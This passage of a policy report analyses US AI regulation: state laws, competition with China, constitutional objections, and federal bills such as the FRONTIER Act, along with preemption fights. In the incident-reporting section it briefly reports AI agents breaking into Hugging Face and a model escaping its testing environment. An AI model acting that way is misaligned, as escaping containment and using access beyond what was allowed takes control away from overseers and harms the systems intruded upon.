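The most prominent example of a company leaving a state is Palantir, a data-analysis company that moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in February 2026. Complete Colorado's opinion article *Palantir’s sudden exit indicates trouble ahead for Colorado* (2026) attributes the move to Colorado's AI act, citing Palantir's mention of the act in its annual report. Denver7's *Departure of Colorado’s largest public company, Palantir, could mean economic pain* reports that the company called the law "onerous and costly" and treats the law as one possible reason for the move.

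Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026) reports that Palantir gave few details when it announced the move and that its first Florida address was a co-working space. Colorado's act had not taken effect at the time, and the state replaced it three months later. The act may have influenced Palantir, but the public evidence doesn't show that it was the deciding factor.

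Wider figures on company moves don't show whether AI laws drive companies away either. The Colorado Chamber Foundation counted 98 companies that had left the state or chosen another since 2019, but Colorado didn't pass its AI act until five years after that date. According to Axios' *Colorado is losing companies to rival states, report finds* (2026), the foundation mainly blamed environmental and labour rules. The state replied that 160 companies had chosen Colorado over the same period because of a tax incentive. California, which has some of the country's most extensive AI laws, was among the main destinations for companies leaving Colorado.

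AI companies received 64.5% of American venture investment by value in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by NVCA, the venture capital industry's association. State laws haven't stopped the boom, although investment might have been higher without them. S&P Global reports that the App Association, which represents small software companies, warns of heavy costs but concedes that the full economic impact "remains uncertain".

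There is better evidence that state laws can keep products away from consumers. Illinois has a strict law on biometric data, such as face scans, that lets people sue over violations. Sony doesn't sell its Aibo robot dog there because the dog recognises faces. In 2018 Google didn't offer people in Illinois or Texas a feature that matched users' selfies with paintings. Supporters of biometric laws may see those absences as proof that the laws protect people's face data.

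SB 53 has had no publicly known effect of this kind, and OpenAI kept releasing models after it took effect. Audits could change that, and the International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* warns that a shortage of auditors could slow releases even for rich developers. The first test will come in Illinois in 2028. So far, the clearest regulatory delays to American frontier models have come from the Trump administration's own actions in June 2026.

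### Competition with China

Trump's December order describes AI as a "race with adversaries for supremacy", and a16z warns that a foreign adversary such as China could build the most important AI technologies. The worry is that American rules would slow American companies but not their Chinese competitors, so the most powerful models would eventually come from a country the United States can't regulate and doesn't trust.

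China has binding AI rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have been responsible for the content it generates, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and registration. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Fortune's *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion article, accepts that Beijing's approach is not light, but complains that American start-ups face many sets of rules while Chinese companies face one. That supports a national standard, but it doesn't show that the standard should be weak.

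The Chinese rules did delay products. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after regulators approved it. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba still built models that compete with American ones. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China, not a lack of money.

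Opponents of regulation can reasonably reply that China's 2023 rules don't apply to research and development that a company doesn't release to the public, so a Chinese laboratory can train a model without registering it. This exemption resembles a16z's distinction between regulating the use of AI and regulating its development. An American law that limited training could therefore put American developers at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

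The size of that disadvantage depends on the rule. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an accident takes little time from research. A company that had to wait months for a licence could lose much of its lead, and the country could lose its lead in a national halt unless China agreed to stop too. Safety rules that require laboratories to protect their models from theft would also help the United States compete, because a stolen model could end up in China.

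### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech or force people to speak. Trump argued in his order that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. He told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs" conflict with the federal ban on deception.

Suppose a bank's program accurately predicts that one group of borrowers defaults more often. A law that made the bank change the prediction to equalise approvals would make the program less accurate. But refusing a loan is a decision about a person, and discrimination law has long regulated such decisions even when they rely on accurate statistics. Colorado has in any case dropped the duty that Trump objected to.

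Chatbots raise a harder free-speech question because their product is text. In the Florida suit against Character.AI, which the parties later settled, the judge declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

Companies also object to laws that make them publish information. a16z argues in its roadmap that such a law may be unconstitutional if the information isn't factual, is controversial or is too burdensome to produce. Perault and Ramaswamy point to federal appeals court rulings against similar disclosure laws for social media. The objection is stronger when a law makes a company give its opinion on a disputed subject, such as how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe, than when it requires plain facts, such as the date of a security breach. Engine reports that a federal court has declined to block California's law on disclosing training data.

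The First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states. If it bars California from requiring a safety report, it also bars Congress from requiring the same report. The free-speech argument therefore supports lighter rules, but it gives no reason to prefer a national standard.

### State burdens on national trade

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states. Courts have concluded that states may not burden that trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law. This principle is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Under the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

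Perault and Ramaswamy argue that some state AI laws fail this test. A developer in Seattle might train a model and never do business in New York, but someone else could use the model to build a service there. If the model is open (anyone can download and modify it), the developer can't reliably keep it out of the state. Perault and Ramaswamy would let states punish harmful uses within their borders and leave the regulation of model development to Congress.

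The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law against selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states. Farmers could change all their operations, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that developers of open models lack those choices. They also note that six of the nine justices wanted to keep the Pike test, and that in 2025 another federal court struck down a Minnesota law that controlled insulin prices in sales outside the state.

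Their argument is stronger against laws that cover small developers than against the frontier laws now on the books. They wrote before New York narrowed its RAISE Act to match California's frontier law. A large frontier developer can afford to follow one safety framework everywhere, much as a large pork producer can change all its farms. California's training-data law applies to developers of any size, so a small open-source developer has a stronger claim that it can't avoid the burden. Even if such a developer won in court, the judge would only block the state law, and Congress would still have to write the national standard.

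## The main AI bills in Congress: what each would require

Members of Congress have drafted several national standards for AI. The most detailed proposals would regulate the developers of the most powerful models and borrow heavily from the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Other bills address harm AI is already causing, such as biased hiring decisions, sexual deepfakes and chatbots that encourage children to hurt themselves. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

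### The Great American AI Act draft

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The draft was 269 pages long, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026).

Much of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covers subjects other than catastrophic risk, including AI lessons in schools, scholarships, job statistics, fraud, the impersonation of federal officials and cooling systems for computers. The bill would also write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The center would evaluate American and foreign systems and publish voluntary security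 guidelines.

The draft's rules for frontier models would apply to developers with more than $50 million in yearly revenue and treat those with more than $500 million as "large". Licensed private organisations would check whether a developer had obeyed the law and whether its precautions were good enough. The draft would also protect employees from retaliation for reporting dangers.

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject. The new bill leaves out the June draft's whistleblower section but adds a power to stop dangerous models. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that, without that section, employees would have no channel for reporting violations. Nat Purser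 of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, had concerns about the draft but called FRONTIER "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in comments published by Capitol Releases.

### Whom FRONTIER covers

The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a general AI model with more than 10^26 operations. It then sorts these companies by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including the revenue and spending of their affiliates:

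- A "frontier developer" only has to pass the computing threshold.
- A "large frontier developer" also has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A "very large frontier developer" has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion.

Companies in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below. A company must meet both financial tests to move up, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however dangerous its model. The June draft would have exempted that laboratory completely.

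A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. This limit is a serious weakness as training methods improve. If a model trained with 10^25 operations became able to help someone build a biological weapon, only Congress could bring its developer under the law.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

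FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, including the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definitions differ mainly on weapons. FRONTIER adds cyber weapons and counts a model's help with a weapon if that help isn't publicly available, while California's law requires expert-level help.

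The bill excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from other software when the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

This definition would exclude biased lending even if it cost victims more than $1 billion in total, because the losses would come from many separate decisions. It would also exclude a chatbot that contributed to several suicides. FRONTIER therefore does almost nothing about the harms that most concern ethics advocates, although it leaves states free to regulate many of them.

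### Frameworks, audits and licensed verifiers

Any frontier developer that releases a new model, or changes one substantially, would have to publish a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. The developer could redact trade secrets and security details but would have to explain why and send the government an unredacted copy.

Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release or use internally, how they protect it from theft, and how they respond to accidents. State laws let companies decide most of this for themselves, but under FRONTIER, the under secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements and would review them every year.

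How much that changes depends on the regulations. The under secretary could require specific tests or ask for little more than the statute's list of topics. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the rulemaking power as "narrow".

An outside auditor would check every year whether a large developer had followed its framework. The rules on independence, access and publication would be much like those in Illinois. The developer couldn't make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

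For very large developers, FRONTIER adds a harder question: are the company's precautions good enough? An "independent verification organisation" (IVO), licensed by the under secretary, would assess them in five steps:

1. The IVO reports at least every six months to the developer and the under secretary, listing any weaknesses and recommending corrections.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do about them.
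3. The IVO has seven more days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. The developer sends the under secretary a response, including this opinion, within 30 days of receiving the original report. It also has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of that report.
5. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has to refer the case to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

The IVO can't block a release. The bill itself doesn't require a developer to make the corrections the IVO recommends, although the regulations could require them in certain cases.

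An IVO judges precautions acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill sets no maximum level of risk. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will cause $20 billion in damage. The expected loss is 0.01 × $20 billion, or $200 million, so the model passes easily. Many people would still be alarmed by a 1% chance of a disaster that size, especially if the victims weren't the people who benefited. The bill also gives no method for weighing deaths against economic gains.

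An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That would give it a reason to be strict. But victims of a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, and the developer chooses and presumably pays its IVO. The bill tries to limit this conflict of interest with funding rules and a yearly report to Congress on IVOs' independence.

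The system would also start slowly. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable IVO gets its licence, very large developers would have up to a year to hire one. The first report could arrive six months after that, about two years after the bill became law, and AI companies release several generations of models in that time.

### Reporting incidents

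All frontier developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the under secretary. If someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Large developers would send the under secretary a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

Unlike California's law, FRONTIER would count loss of control over a model, or any theft of its weights (the learned numbers that make it work), as an incident even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company whose agents misbehaved could argue that it could have stopped them at any time.

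The June draft would also have required a report after any failure of a model's safety measures, but the July bill dropped this requirement. It might have covered every successful attempt to trick a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer, and officials would have received far more reports than they could use. But dropping it may also have excluded some of the near misses that safety advocates want to hear about.

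### Emergency orders

The secretary of commerce could restrict or stop the training, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has four steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary finding. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary can skip this step if there is no time.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts for up to 45 days.
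3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide the case within 30 days of that request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. To keep the restriction in place, the secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts for 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the current facts.

An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by making a close copy. Congress would receive each order within three days, and the secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions if necessary.

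A developer can challenge a final order before a federal court in Washington, but courts cannot review a provisional order on its own except to decide whether the law is constitutional. A provisional order could therefore shut a company out of the market for 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring the government to go to court within 72 hours. Forty-five days gives officials time to examine a complicated model, but a company could lose much of its lead in that time.

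The bill would also bar any official, including the president, from using other powers to limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This provision responds to the worry about informal licensing that followed the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June. It might not have prevented that action, though, because officials could have argued that the export controls were meant to keep a model away from foreigners rather than to prevent an imminent catastrophe.

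### Three developers and their fines

Three imaginary companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, show how the tiers work. Each has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The revenue and spending figures cover the past 36 months.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $30 million | $200 million | $8 billion |
| AI spending | Any amount | $3 billion | $20 billion |
| Tier | Frontier developer | Large | Very large |
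| Report on each new model it releases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Possible emergency orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety framework and yearly audit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Registration and summaries of internal risks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Licensed IVO | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for an incident report ten days late | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Maximum fine for ten days without registration | None | $100,000 | $100,000 |
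| Maximum fine for defying an emergency order for ten days | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |

Most violations carry a fine of up to $1 million for each day they continue. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, and the penalty for defying an emergency order is up to $10 million a day. Anyone who willfully defies an emergency order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

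The maximum fines don't depend on a company's size. Ten million dollars is a third of Alder's revenue over three years, 5% of Birch's and about 0.13% of Cedar's. A judge could fine Alder less, but even the maximum fine for a late report would barely affect Cedar, which probably has the most capable model. Cedar would have more reason to avoid an emergency order, because losing the use of its model could cost it far more than any fine.

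The US attorney general could sue for any of these penalties. State attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports could sue too, except over emergency orders. If both sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait. Injured people would get no new right to sue developers.

### Trahan's November revision

The break-in at Hugging Face became public just as the sponsors were introducing FRONTIER. One sponsor, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, cited a model's escape from its developer's testing environment in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Another, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, called the bill "not perfect" but a step in the right direction. In August he pushed to add language on containing models, Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes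 to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. So H.R. 9925 was still the only complete version then. LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Other proposals for frontier models

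On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of a competing bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It would also require safety frameworks and incident reports. According to the announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would add civil penalties, outside checks on the companies' work and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

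The bills differ most clearly on state law. The SAFE AI Act would set a federal floor, so states could adopt stronger protections, while FRONTIER would stop states from adding their own rules on catastrophic-risk reporting and audits. Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text, so important details, such as how long an emergency order could last, may change.

In September, safety and consumer groups made three minimum demands of the Senate in a joint letter published by ARI (2026): binding government safety standards, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. FRONTIER meets the demand for evaluations but only partly meets the demand for binding standards, because officials would set minimum requirements for frameworks while developers would still choose many of their own limits. It would not leave states free to go further. The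 SAFE AI outline would, but how far it meets the other two demands will depend on the final text.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed something closer to licensing in September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), on which Congress has not voted, would create a testing programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. A developer that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day, the maximum penalty under FRONTIER for a typical violation. The programme would also give Congress evidence for permanent rules. The bill mainly requires developers to take part, so a model could do badly in the tests without automatically being banned.

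Unlike these lists of requirements, a "duty of care" tells companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and leaves regulators or courts to decide later what was reasonable. The rule doesn't become outdated when the technology changes, but a company can't be sure in advance that it has done enough. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included such a duty in the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which she outlined in December 2025. It would require developers to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users. That would protect a teenager talking to a chatbot, but a job applicant rejected by an employer's software isn't a user, and neither is someone killed by a virus engineered with AI's help.

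Other Senate proposals include Mark Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board and an October framework from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee.

### The AI Civil Rights Act

The AI Civil Rights Act is the broadest bill on algorithmic discrimination. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, both Democrats, introduced it in 2024 and again in December 2025. It covers algorithms that make or influence important decisions in areas such as employment, housing, credit, health care, education and criminal justice. It has no computing threshold, because a landlord can use a simple program to reject tenants as easily as a frontier model.

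The bill would forbid developers and deployers from selling or using an algorithm that causes an unjustified disparate impact. A company could defend unequal results by showing that its method serves a substantial and legitimate need that a less discriminatory method couldn't meet. Before releasing an algorithm, the company would have to check whether it could plausibly cause harm and, if so, have an independent auditor examine it. Companies would repeat these checks every year after release and publish summaries.

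The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and the people affected could all enforce the bill. The 2024 version would let a successful plaintiff collect three times her losses or $15,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Without a minimum sum, few lawyers would take the case of a job applicant who can't prove she would have been hired.

These rules would have helped Derek Mobley in his suit against Workday. The bill covers developers directly, so he wouldn't have needed to argue that a software vendor acts as an employer's agent. The yearly checks would also have produced some of the evidence his lawyers are still trying to obtain. Far more companies would have to pay to comply with this bill than with FRONTIER, including many that only buy software. Opponents of disparate-impact liability would reject the bill's central rule even if compliance cost little.

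### Suing over sexual deepfakes

The DEFIANCE Act is much narrower. Under the criminal provisions of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a victim has to wait for prosecutors to act, and a conviction doesn't necessarily bring her any money. DEFIANCE would let her sue a person who knowingly made, shared or asked for the image, if that person knew she hadn't consented or recklessly ignored the possibility.

She could claim $150,000 without proving a financial loss, or $250,000 if the image was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The court could let her use a pseudonym, which might keep the lawsuit from drawing more attention to the image. She would have ten years to sue.

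The bill mainly gives victims a remedy against the people who make and spread deepfakes. It will help less if the victim can't find out who made the image, or if that person is a classmate with no money. It also doesn't require companies to build image generators that refuse to make deepfakes.

### Chatbots and minors

Bills on children's use of chatbots differ mainly in whether they would ban AI companions for minors, require parental consent or require warnings to users. Hawley and Blumenthal's GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, is the strictest. As introduced, it would require chatbot companies to verify every user's age and bar minors from using AI companions. Every chatbot would have to tell users that it isn't human at the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes after that. A company that knowingly or recklessly offered a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct from minors or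 encourages suicide could be fined up to $100,000.

The CHAT Act, from the Ohio Republican Jon Husted, would let minors use companion chatbots with a parent's consent. Companies would have to block sexual content for minors and tell parents if a child expressed suicidal thoughts. In the House, Houchin and the Massachusetts Democrat Jake Auchincloss proposed the SAFE BOTS Act, which relies more on warnings. A chatbot would have to tell minors that it is an AI system, give them hotline information when suicide came up, and suggest a break after three hours.

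Stricter bills protect children better only if age checks work. To reliably keep a 14-year-old out, a company has to ask adults for identity documents or similar proof, which creates a store of personal data that hackers could steal. Warnings avoid that problem, but a reminder probably wouldn't stop a teenager who already knows that the chatbot is a machine and has become attached to it anyway. Parental consent could also put some children at risk, for example if a teenager in an abusive home confides in a chatbot and the company alerts the abuser.

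### Who pays when AI causes harm

In September 2025 Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under a federal liability law. An injured person could sue a developer for designing a system carelessly, failing to warn of a danger, breaking an express promise about the system or selling it in an unreasonably dangerous condition. A deployer could be liable too if it substantially changed or deliberately misused the system. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue.

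This would mean that parents of a child harmed by a chatbot no longer had to argue that software counts as a product, a question the Florida case against Character.AI left unsettled. They would still have to prove that a defect caused the injury, which can be hard when a chatbot gives different answers to the same question and only the company has the full records.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, takes the opposite approach in the RISE Act of June 2025. It would protect developers from lawsuits over mistakes their systems make when used by professionals such as doctors or lawyers. In return, developers would have to publish their models' specifications and known limitations, and they would lose the protection if they acted recklessly. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis could still sue her doctor, which would give the doctor a strong reason to check the AI's answer. But she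 couldn't recover anything from the developer, which is best placed to fix the model.

Liability appeals to both safety and ethics advocates because it gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm of any size. It works better for an injury to a single child than for a catastrophe, where the damage could cost more than the developer owns.

### The bills side by side

FRONTIER reflects safety advocates' priorities, but it also gives industry much of the single standard it wants. The AI Civil Rights Act matches ethics advocates' demands most closely. Ethics advocates also support the chatbot and deepfake bills, as do conservatives who rarely favour new rules for business.

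| Bill | Main duty | Enforcer | Status | Whose priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports | Commerce Department; US and state attorneys general | Introduced July 2026; updated summary November 2026 | Safety, and a single national standard |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety frameworks, outside checks and incident reports | Federal government | Outline, November 2026 | Safety |
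| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Government testing of advanced models | Federal government | Introduced September 2025 | Safety |
| AI Civil Rights Act | No unjustified disparate impact; independent audits | FTC, state attorneys general and people affected | Reintroduced December 2025 | Ethics |
| DEFIANCE Act | No sexual deepfakes without consent | Victims | Passed Senate January 2026 | Ethics |
| GUARD Act | Age checks; no AI companions for minors | US and state attorneys general | Introduced October 2025 | Ethics, especially child safety |
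| AI LEAD Act | Reasonably safe design and warnings | US and state attorneys general; injured people | Introduced September 2025 | Both |
| RISE Act | Disclosure in return for protection from lawsuits | Courts, which could refuse the protection | Introduced June 2025 | Light rules |

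## Whether federal law should override state AI laws

Anyone who wants a federal AI law has to decide what should happen to existing state laws. The White House and most large technology companies want Congress to replace many of them. Most ethics groups and many safety groups want to keep them. Members of Congress who agree on testing and audits can still disagree about this, and some in both parties would reject a bill because of it.

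### How preemption works

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can list the state laws it is replacing. If it doesn't, a court may still find that a state law is overridden because it gets in the way of a federal one, or because Congress has regulated the subject so thoroughly that it left no room for the states. Congress hasn't passed a general AI law, so state AI laws have had little federal law to conflict with.

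A federal rule can be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Suppose Congress gave developers 72 hours to report a serious AI accident. California could still require a report within 24 hours if the rule were a floor, but no state could set a shorter deadline if it were a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and about 30 states have set higher minimums. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is a ceiling because it stops states from regulating airlines' fares and routes.

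Congress can also suspend state laws without putting any federal rules in their place. In 1998 it temporarily barred states from introducing new taxes on internet access. It renewed that moratorium several times and made it permanent in 2016, so opponents of a temporary ban on state AI laws have some reason to doubt that it would end on time.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Republican leaders had put it in the tax and spending bill that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. States could still have applied general laws, such as those against fraud, to AI. But the ban would have blocked enforcement of nearly every restriction they had written specifically for AI, and the bill included no federal restrictions to replace them.

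People who rarely campaign together opposed the ban. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it, as did 17 Republican governors and 260 state legislators from all 50 states. Unions, civil rights organisations, child-safety groups, AI safety groups and the populist conservative Steve Bannon also objected. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the House bill, said she would have voted no if she had known the ban was in it.

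They opposed the ban for different reasons. The governors wanted to keep their states' authority, and Tennessee had a 2024 law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Ethics advocates wanted rules on hiring and chatbots. Safety advocates were trying to pass frontier laws in California and New York, and the ban would have made those laws useless before they took effect.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz tried to save the ban by tying it to federal broadband money. At the end of June he and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on children's safety and artists' likenesses, as long as those laws didn't burden AI too heavily. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

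That vote exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove the ban once Blackburn had withdrawn her support and it was going to lose. But the spending bill needed only a simple majority, and the ban's supporters failed to hold one in a Senate their own party controlled.

Republican leaders tried again that November to block state AI laws, this time through the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Trump publicly asked for a single federal standard. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, some Republicans wanted a compromise that would let states keep passing laws to protect children or prevent fraud. Those exceptions would have helped ethics advocates much more than safety advocates, since New York's RAISE Act, a safety law, is about neither. In early December the leaders left the block out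 of the bill.

### The December 2025 order

Trump signed his order against state AI laws on 11 December, about a week later. A president can't repeal a state law, so he instructed federal agencies to use the powers they already had:

- The attorney general had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026.
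- The department also had to restrict access to billions of dollars in broadband funding for states with such laws, as S&P Global reported. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission had to examine whether federal rules or policies could override some state requirements.
- Two White House advisers had to draft a recommendation for a federal law.

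The order exempts state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the state's own purchase and use of AI, but only from the law that the advisers were to recommend. The exemptions don't stop the task force from suing over a state law on child safety. In January a Justice Department memo created the task force and gave it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with Trump's policy. One ground for these challenges is that such laws unconstitutionally regulate trade between states.

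The funding threat is legally weak. Congress may attach conditions to federal money, but it has to make them clear before a state accepts. Congress didn't mention AI laws when it created the main broadband programme in 2021, so a state that lost money could argue that the president, not Congress, had set the condition. The threat could still work on a rural state that needs the money and has few AI companies to regulate. Its legislators might drop an AI bill rather than spend years in court.

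The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since the order and argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about the president, but an agency's regulation can override state law if Congress has given the agency authority over the subject. No statute clearly gives any agency that authority over AI in general.

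### The cases in Colorado and Minnesota

In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. The act was the only state AI law that Trump's order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department objected to the act's exemption for AI systems that companies use to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. It argued that the exemption let companies deliberately treat people differently without the justification the Constitution requires, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

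Colorado's legislators replaced the act in May, before any court had decided whether it was constitutional. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure on them, but it set no precedent that would bind other states.

xAI did worse in Minnesota, which banned "nudification" technology, meaning AI that adds realistic intimate body parts to a picture of someone. The law took effect on 1 August 2026 and carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued five days earlier, arguing that the ban restricted too much lawful speech. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported that the Justice Department had filed in the company's support.

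On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the ban. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he relied mainly on xAI's delay of nearly three months after the law passed and its failure to show irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he also found, "without hesitation", that the balance of interests favoured the state. xAI appealed the same day.

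Neither case has settled whether states may regulate AI developers, but the Minnesota case may have hurt the administration politically with conservatives who want states to protect women and children from AI. They had been told that a national standard would leave room for such laws, and then federal lawyers sided with a company fighting one.

### From "undue burdens" to a defined list

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" while preserving some state authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. That wording leaves most of the dispute unresolved because every rule burdens someone. If Congress put the phrase into a statute, judges would have to decide law by law which burdens were undue.

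In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a narrower override of state laws in the draft Great American AI Act. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development included choosing a model's training goals, training or fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. States could still have enforced general laws and regulated how companies offer or use AI after release.

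But many laws affect both stages. A state law forbidding chatbots to encourage suicide, for example, would be written to regulate a finished product, but the company might be able to comply only by retraining its model, which the draft counts as development. The Future of Privacy Forum warned that the line would be hard to draw for any law that requires changes to how a company trains, tests or designs a model.

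In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, predicts that courts would look at what a law makes companies do, regardless of the subject in its title. He cites a 2012 Supreme Court case about pigs. Federal law barred states from adding rules for slaughterhouses, so California had banned the sale of certain meat instead. The court struck down the ban because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses.

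By the same reasoning, Bullock thinks the June draft would almost certainly have overridden Texas's TRAIGA, California's AB 2013 on training data and Colorado's new law on automated decisions. It might also have overridden many state laws on children's chatbots. Roll Call reported a shorter list from Trahan's office: AB 2013, part of California's law on marking AI-generated content, and the three state frontier laws. The office wrote that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws, but the draft's text did not distinguish federalizing them from overriding them.

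The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, takes a different approach. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) names three subjects on which states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers:

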